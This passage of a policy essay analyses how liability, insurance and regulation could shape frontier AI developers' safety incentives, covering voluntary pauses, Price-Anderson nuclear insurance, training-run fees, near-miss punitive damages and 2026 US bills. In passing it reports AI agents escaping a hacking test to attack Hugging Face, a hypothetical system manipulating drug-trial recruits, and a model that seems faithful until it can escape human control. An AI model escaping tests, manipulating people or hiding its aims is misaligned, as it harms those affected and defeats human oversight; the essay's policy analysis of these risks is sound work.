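The European Commission may open formal cases against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The EU's AI Act has exemptions for research, which could help the developers because the incidents happened during testing. But the Commission could argue that they failed to assess the risks of their research.

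### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will continue and set the pace for everybody.

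Anthropic paused some work that summer, so Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was too pessimistic in headlining its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". But the new policy gives the least protection when competition is closest, which is also when a developer has most reason to skimp on safety. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would carry on while it paused, but every other developer can use the same argument to justify not pausing.

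Anthropic now publishes safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers areas such as protecting its models from theft and preventing them from causing harm on their own. Public goals make it easier for outsiders to notice when the company falls short, though they don't stop it from releasing a model.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety. Developers were willing to accept evaluators, which don't require them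 to stop working, but none agreed to slow down alone.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The FTC's investigation into AI labs became public a day later (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

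An auditor can be useful even under a voluntary agreement, because it may find problems that managers have missed or would rather ignore. Voluntary promises may also be partly enforceable. California claims that OpenAI deceived the public by making safety promises that it didn't keep, and the FTC can sue companies for deceptive claims. The risk of being sued gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

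### Why a developer might want a rule for everyone

*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November the leaders of both companies again asked for stricter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses. A company may have reason to ask the government to require a precaution it could take voluntarily, because a precaution that is too expensive for one developer can be worthwhile if its rivals have to take it too.

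Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Testing it properly would cost a developer $100 million. It would save that developer $150 million in expected losses, and save its rival another $150 million, because an accident would damage the reputation of both. If only one developer tests, the delay also moves $200 million of profit from it to its rival. Compared with a situation where neither tests, each developer's gain is:

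| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $200 million | −$150 million |
| Developer doesn't test | $350 million | nothing |

Each developer is $150 million better off if it doesn't test, whatever its rival does. So neither tests, although each would gain $200 million if both did. A rule that applied to both would solve this if breaking it reliably cost more than $150 million. A rule that applied to only one would leave that developer $150 million worse off. Competition for customers causes the problem here, because without the $200 million shift, each developer would gain $50 million by testing even if its rival didn't.

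The two developers could instead sign a private agreement to test, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. An agreement between competitors to delay their products might also break competition law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

Developers may also have less admirable reasons for wanting regulation. A large company can afford paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, and a weak national law could replace stricter state ones. A company also risks little by asking for rules if it expects the government to refuse. General support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of a developer's intentions, and its position on particular bills and penalties is more informative.

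Even sincere developers would support only rules that benefit the industry. If the tests in the example cost $400 million, each developer would lose $100 million under a rule that required both to test. Both would have a financial reason to oppose the rule, even if the tests prevented billions of dollars of expected harm to the public.

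## Can compulsory insurance or shared liability make firms pay in advance?

A firm with liability insurance pays a smaller, certain premium every year instead of risking a larger bill after a disaster. Insurers charge dangerous firms more, so even a firm that could never pay for a disaster itself can save money by making one less likely. Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so a government that wants this effect has to make insurance compulsory.

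Suppose the example plant's owner is worth only $2 billion, but the law requires $10 billion of cover. A fair premium, equal to expected claims, is $100 million a year without the precautions and $20 million with them. The precautions cost $40 million and save $80 million in premiums, so the owner buys them.

If the law requires only $2 billion of cover, the precautions cut the premium from $20 million to $4 million. An uninsured owner would save the same $16 million by taking them, so the requirement adds no incentive. The precautions pay for themselves only once the required cover reaches $5 billion.

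A premium also comes out of this year's budget, so it can influence a manager who expects to leave before any accident or who thinks an accident is almost impossible.

### What the insurer has to know

The insurer has to be able to tell whether the precautions are in place. If it can't, and charges every plant $100 million, an owner worth $6 billion that would have bought the precautions without insurance now saves nothing by buying them. Compulsory insurance then makes the plant more dangerous, a problem known as moral hazard.

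An insurer that covers the full $10 billion has a financial reason to inspect the plant closely, since the precautions cut its expected claims by $80 million a year. It can send engineers, or refuse to cover a plant that lacks the equipment. It could also make the owner pay the first part of any claim, but that part would have to be $5 billion to make the precautions worthwhile for the owner on its own, and an owner worth $2 billion couldn't pay that much.

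Insurers also pay only what the owner legally owes. If courts would hold the owner liable one time in four, taking precautions would cut the premium from $25 million to $5 million, which isn't enough of a saving to justify them. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued to a group advising California on frontier AI that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless the companies are legally liable for them.

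An insurer may find it cheaper to defeat claims than to prevent harm. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how, after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Insurance also works less well when harm takes years to appear. Insurers that covered asbestos companies in the 1950s and 1960s faced the claims decades later, too late to raise the premiums of the firms responsible. For the same reason, insurance would probably have done little about DuPont's PFOA pollution.

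### How American nuclear plants insure

When the US government opened nuclear power to private companies, electricity companies largely stayed away because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to have cover but limits what they can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers:

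| Source of compensation | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Charge after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

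The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. In return, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Victims may still have to wait for compensation, because owners pay at most $24.7 million of the charge per reactor each year.

The private layer of insurance has been enough to cover claims so far. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

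Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because owners don't pay to insure the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. American law would cap liability for a similar accident at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed fund, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both are right, but Congress could have provided the fund without a cap by requiring the same insurance and leaving owners liable for any damage beyond it.

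Equal charges also mean that a careful owner pays as much per reactor as the owner that caused the accident. A measure that cut the yearly chance of a very large accident at one reactor by 0.1 percentage points would save that reactor's owner about $158,000 a year in expected charges, and save the owners of the other 94 reactors about $15 million in total. The owner has other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys an expensive reactor. The charges also give every owner a financial interest in how the others run their plants.

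### Did the industry's own bodies make reactors safer?

After Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants using teams that include engineers from other operators. It scores each plant's safety but normally keeps the scores private, so it relies on pressure from other operators rather than the public.

The regulator also began to require insurance for cleaning up the plant itself, because it feared that owners couldn't afford the work. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited sells this cover. It is a mutual insurer, owned by the operators it insures, so they share the gains when there are fewer accidents.

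Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold while output per plant has risen, "in no small part thanks to insurers". He works for an AI insurer, and the trend alone doesn't show that insurers deserve that much credit. The government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators learned that badly run reactors spend a lot of time shut down. These changes affected the whole country at about the same time, so there is no comparison group like the one that showed insurance working among Texas oil drillers.

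There is better evidence that insurers can recognise a safe reactor. American Nuclear Insurers, the group of insurers that provides the private liability layer, employs nuclear engineers and charges more for plants that do badly in its inspections. According to Trout, its ratings tend to agree with the government's reports and the institute's private scores.

The premiums are too small to have changed much. The average site paid about $1.5 million for liability cover in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns that in less than two days. If insurers and the institute did make reactors safer, they probably did so through inspections, pressure from other operators, and the requirement that a plant have cover to run.

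### Why cyber insurance disappointed

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but did little to improve security, for three reasons:

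- Insurers had poor data. Companies didn't report many attacks, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
- They relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of a password) while forgetting to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security didn't make cover cheaper.
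- One attack could hit thousands of customers at once, because so many companies use the same software and cloud providers. Insurers responded by limiting cover and excluding some of the worst attacks.

Competition made this worse, because an insurer that pays for a thorough inspection or security research may then lose the safer customer to a rival that charges less. Some insurers also avoided collecting detailed records of attacks, because victims' lawyers might obtain them.

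Trout replies that insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and insist on certain protections before selling a policy. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the major attacks WannaCry and NotPetya, insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums. But an insurer can make money from customers with terrible security if it charges them enough, so profitability doesn't answer the complaint that insurance left security much as it was.

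Like reactor owners, AI developers are few, so one specialised insurer could get to know each one well. But their technology changes every few months, while a reactor runs for decades, and criminals would adapt to whatever safeguards an insurer required, as they do in cyber insurance.

### What AI companies can buy now

By late 2026, insurers were mostly trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has written clauses that exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies in 49 states by the middle of the year, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only lets an insurer use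 a clause, so the count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an unnamed report that puts more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in such policies. If that is roughly right, most insurers are carrying AI risks they haven't priced, and their customers have no financial reason to reduce those risks.

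Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that much cover doesn't exist. Some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

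Developers have started to bear these risks themselves. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Doing so would help victims, but nobody outside would then have a reason to inspect the company.

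### Trout's mandate

Trout proposes that only the few frontier developers should have to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive isn't independent. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks.

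He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million in coverage. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers didn't. A mutual should be cheaper and would have more reason to fund safety research. It could also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does.

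Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the limit each year. Even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Developers could afford that, but a premium this small relative to revenue would give them only a modest reason to be safer. If better safeguards halved the premium, a developer would save $100 million a year.

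The largest developers can already pay far more than $2 billion, so this mandate would do little about judgment-proofness, which Trout doesn't consider the main problem. Its value would come mostly from creating an organisation that can inspect every developer and withhold the cover they need to operate. A mandate for $100 million of general cover, spread over thousands of AI companies, wouldn't give any insurer enough reason to develop the expertise for those inspections.

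A single insurer could also have a reason to hold back safety research. Under negligence law, courts often judge a firm against normal practice in its industry, so research that raised the standard could make more of the insurer's customers liable. Trout therefore wants strict liability for the insured catastrophes. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* argues that wider strict liability for AI would make compensating people through insurance much more expensive. This objection is stronger for everyday accidents than for a few named catastrophes, where the alternative is often no compensation.

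### A fee for each training run

For disasters too large to insure, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government act as the insurer. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to take part:

1. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Experts, including the developers, estimate how likely each disaster is. The government repeats the survey regularly, perhaps every year.
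3. The developer pays a fee for each training run, based on these estimates and the computing power it uses.
4. The government spends the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research.

Developers would want to understate the risk. Trout would pay people for their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which everyone also predicts what the others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. In theory, people then earn the most by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do the same. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

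Quadratic financing would use the research money to reward cooperation. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The $100 million safety tool described earlier would save each of five developers $40 million. If each gave $4 million, the formula would provide the full $100 million, of which the government would pay $80 million. If one developer dropped out, the project would get only $64 million, so withdrawing $4 million would reduce its funding by $36 million. Developers could abuse this by secretly splitting one contribution into several, and Trout accepts that both methods need more testing.

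### Paying for a rival's disaster

Under Friedman's proposal, which he calls shared residual liability, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first. If it ran out of money, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He based the idea on the American funds through which insurers pay claims owed by an insurer that has failed.

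Suppose a developer causes $400 billion of harm but can pay only $150 billion. The other developers would owe the remaining $250 billion, and a rival responsible for 20% of that would owe $50 billion. If this disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the rival would expect to lose $50 million a year, enough to justify a serious effort to check what the first developer was doing. If there were only a 30% chance that a court would hold the first developer liable, the rival's expected loss would fall to $15 million a year. Friedman accepts that his proposal needs effective liability law.

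A developer that causes a disaster loses everything it has whether or not its rivals share the liability, so sharing it doesn't directly give the developer a new reason to be careful. Any effect has to come through the rivals, who could agree on safety standards, pay for outside audits or form a mutual insurer that would charge risky members more. Friedman also considers making the rivals pay before the responsible developer is ruined, since its collapse might interrupt important safety work. This would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, so he suggests it might have to repay them over time.

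### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers have an even more basic problem, because they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist.

Nuclear insurers priced accident risk with very little data. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be closer to the accident record. However, premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed.

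Trout finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. For AI, he proposes that insurers test models by attacking them, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction. Such testing should help, but developers' own tests missed the behaviour behind the break-ins of 2026.

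An insurer that can't judge safety can still charge by size. A flat $100 million premium wouldn't make the plant's owner buy the precautions, but the owner would close the plant if it earned less than that. Similarly, crude premiums could lead developers to train and release fewer models, even if they didn't make each model safer.

### Careful developers paying for careless ones

Charging by size also makes careful developers subsidise careless ones. Friedman's measures of risk mostly reflect size, as does the computing power in Trout's fee, so a developer with excellent safeguards could pay the same as an equally large one with none. Trout finds this fault in the fees that reactor owners once paid the government, which depended only on a plant's maximum power. His own scheme would avoid it only if the survey covered each developer's safeguards as well as the size of its models.

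Friedman sees a benefit in making developers liable for harm caused by one another, since a developer that fears a reckless rival has more reason to monitor it. But if AI developers let competitors' engineers inspect them, they would reveal their secrets. The monitoring would probably have to be done by an independent inspector, employed either by a mutual insurer or jointly by the developers.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

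Sharing the cost among developers raises more money than any one of them has, but the pool is still limited. The 95 reactors can together provide about $15 billion. Five AI developers could match that by promising $3 billion each, which the richest could easily do. Friedman's example of a very large disaster is the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any group of companies could pay. A disaster caused by one developer would probably also lower the value of the others, just when they had to raise money for the victims.

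The government's fee is the only one of the three proposals that could make developers count such a loss in full, because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards. Trout points out that even governments couldn't compensate people for human extinction, but a developer would still have paid for the risk in advance. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $16 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1.6 billion, and a developer that halved the risk would save $800 million. If the experts instead put the chance at 1 in a million, the fee would be $16 million, and there would be no past disasters to check either estimate against.

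## Which liability rules and safety regulations would change AI developers' incentives?

No developer could pay for a disaster that did trillions of dollars of harm, and after the worst disasters there might be no working court to order payment. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should therefore make developers pay heavily for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Most proposals before the US Congress in late 2026 relied on other tools, including ordinary lawsuits, outside audits, incident reports and the power to stop a dangerous model.

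### Paying for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the law already imposes strict liability on them. Under negligence, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests and installed the usual filters, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil thinks the usual safeguards may not be good enough, so a developer could meet every accepted standard and still be doing something too dangerous.

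Strict liability has little effect on a developer that would lose everything in a catastrophe anyway, so one proposal adds punitive damages for near misses that hurt somebody. Suppose a company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a drug trial, and the system, struggling to find volunteers, manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make those responsible pay for the side effects and for the risk that a system capable of such deception could have caused a far larger disaster.

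American law doesn't allow this now. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and he finds no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that never happened. Judges could change both rules, but he thinks legislatures are more likely to. With a statute, developers would also know the rules before the first accident.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Its developer could pay at most $150 billion. Smaller accidents with the same cause, each doing $100 million of harm, are 100 times as likely. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of both. It would save society at least $500 million a year, but a developer that pays only compensation would save about $8 million a year and so wouldn't buy it.

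Under Weil's rule, each smaller accident carries a share of the catastrophe's harm. If *h* is that harm and *n* is the number of smaller accidents expected for each catastrophe, punitive damages should be

*h* / *n*.

Here that is $100 billion. The developer now has a 1% chance each year of owing a sum it can actually pay, and the precaution saves it about $500 million a year. If smaller accidents are too rare, though, the award grows beyond what the developer owns:

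| Smaller accidents per catastrophe | Yearly chance of one | Punitive damages needed | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $10 billion | $500 million |
| 100 | 1% | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | $1 trillion, of which it could pay $150 billion | $75 million |

The rule can therefore cover only catastrophes whose damages are at most *n* times what the developer can pay. Weil makes the same point with his own numbers and accepts that ten warnings per catastrophe would probably be too few.

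### Problems with charging for near misses

The court would have to estimate a probability that nobody has measured. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack. If experts thought one such attack in 10,000 would become a $1 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages would be $100 million. If they thought it was one in 100, the award would be $10 billion, or a fifth of OpenAI's reported run rate. Until there are better methods of estimating these risks, the award would depend mostly on which experts the court believed. Weil wants safety researchers to prioritize developing such methods.

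A $100 billion award for a $100 million accident would also be 1,000 times the harm done, far above the rough constitutional limit of ten times. A legislature can't remove that limit just by passing a law. A civil penalty that the developer pays to the government might be more likely to survive a court challenge, but courts could strike that down too.

A developer might also remove the warning signs without reducing the danger, for example by training a model to stop misbehaving in ways that users notice without making it any less likely to misbehave elsewhere. He replies that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. This is sensible, but when the cheapest way to prevent the small accident is a superficial fix, the developer would face no punitive damages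 and so would have no extra reason to find the deeper fault.

This reply also doesn't address concealment. A developer that expected a court to award $100 billion against it would have a very strong reason to settle with victims in secret. And if an AI agent escaped from a test without hurting anyone, nobody could sue.

Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. Weil notes that a more capable system might appear to serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. If such warning accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs. He also thinks liability can't produce enough basic safety research, and suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

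### Rules that work before anyone is hurt

Weil prefers liability partly because developers understand their models better than regulators do. But two of Shavell's other considerations, whether the firm could pay and whether anyone would sue it, favour regulation for an AI catastrophe. Governments could use four main kinds of rule:

- Safety standards set out what a developer must do before it trains or releases a model. They work even on a developer with few assets, and they ease the pressure of competition.
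- Independent audits uncover problems that a developer is hiding or hasn't noticed. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off in its contractor chats for eleven months, and an auditor who checked every six months would have had a good chance of finding the gap sooner.
- Incident reporting lets one developer's near miss warn the others. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.
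- Authority to delay or stop a training run or a release deals with late payment, since the developer loses money immediately.

These rules depend on one another. An auditor needs a standard to check against, and a regulator can't stop a dangerous training run it doesn't know about.

Audits work badly if the auditor wants to please the developer. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage bonds, and many of those bonds got the top rating. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself or withdrawing the licences of lenient ones.

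Penalties also need to exceed what a developer gains by breaking the rules. California's $1 million maximum penalty is less than the $6.5 million that Anthropic could gain in the earlier example by skipping a promised test. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated the missing test as a continuing violation under that draft, six months of daily fines could reach about $180 million.

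### The liability bills

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products do, as other manufacturers must (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He predicted that developers who expected to be liable would give more attention to how they train their models (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

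The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives its main terms:

- People who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the existing federal law against hacking.
- Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.
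- Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to block hacking by agents.

This is much closer to negligence than to Weil's proposal, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. The criminal part could still matter a lot to executives, and the phrase "had reason to know" should make it harder for them to escape liability by avoiding bad news. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, so a developer in a similar case could hardly claim ignorance, and the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

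Hawley had already sponsored a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it would let individuals and governments sue developers under federal product liability law, on grounds including defective design, failure to warn and strict liability. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major AI provider's contract already makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract can't take away the right to sue from someone who didn't sign it, but it can push costs onto customers who know less than the developer about the model's faults.

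On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Market pressure protects third parties least, so they are the right group to help. The bill's effect would depend on what victims still had to prove.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model bill for states. It would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability, which lets victims collect full damages from any one of the companies responsible. This would help victims when a small company that can't pay has built the harmful product on a rich developer's model.

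### The regulation bills

The most detailed House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

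The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system. The penalty would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At Anthropic's run rate of about $68 billion, $20 million is less than three hours' revenue. An order might cover a model that brings in half the company's sales, or about $93 million a day. The lost profit could be as low as $9 million a day if costs fell along with sales, or close to $93 million if most costs were fixed. In the second case, defying the order and paying the fine would cost less than complying. A court could add further penalties, but the bill's fine alone isn't large enough to reliably deter defiance.

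The bill also excludes the cases where the evidence of danger is strongest. It covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It wouldn't have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on an unreleased model and escaped from a test.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also published her plan on 7 October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write risk-based safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* adds that developers would have to report dangerous incidents and would be legally accountable for foreseeable harm. The plan combines liability with rules that apply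 before harm occurs, as Shavell usually recommends, but it is an outline without penalties or legal definitions.

| Proposal | Main tool | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Announced 1 October, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft of 7 October, not passed |
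| Cantwell's framework | Standards, audits and accountability | Outline of 7 October |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, reporting and power to suspend | Introduced in July, being rewritten by Trahan |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders | In committee in late November |

Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy formally introduced their bill or only announced it. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

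Their chances should then improve, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the party was preparing bills on independent testing and company liability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter laws, but that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December.

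President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need substantial Republican support to override one.

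### The case against stricter rules

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, worries that liability would give judges and juries too much power over a technology with thousands of uses. Because they would decide case by case, after the harm, developers couldn't know in advance what they would consider reasonable, and might withhold useful models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers who volunteer. Certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

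Private certifiers could probably update their standards faster than Congress can. But developers would choose whether to join, and certifiers might compete for them by being lenient. The protection would also remove liability for misuse, which is one of the most likely causes of a catastrophe. The scheme's safety would then depend almost entirely on how well the government supervised the certifiers.

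Weil responds to the worry that liability would slow innovation by arguing that it does so only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. This holds only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion a year, is worth another $10 billion to users beyond what they pay, and is expected to cause $2 billion in harm. Society gains $9 billion, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion by offering the model. The developer could raise its prices, as Weil expects, but not if it gives the model away. Strict liability could therefore especially discourage developers from offering free models, including some that do more good than harm.

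Safety standards that prescribe particular techniques can go out of date within months. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* therefore prefers NIST's flexible guidance, which is usually voluntary, to detailed mandates. But voluntary guidance doesn't constrain a developer that gains by ignoring it. A better approach is to require a result, such as evidence that agents can't reach the internet from a closed test, and let developers choose how to achieve it. Weil argues that no rules short of a ban on models above a certain level of ability could ensure safety. He may be right, but a rule that only makes a disaster less likely can still be worth having.

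Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. It would require testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only the Commerce Department could suspend a model.

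A judge can stop officials from abusing a shutdown power, but Anthropic also has a direct interest in this safeguard because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The draft would also override some state laws, but the framework behind it would apply only to the largest developers, so it doesn't look like an attempt to burden small rivals with paperwork. AFP reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

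### How a weak rule can reduce safety

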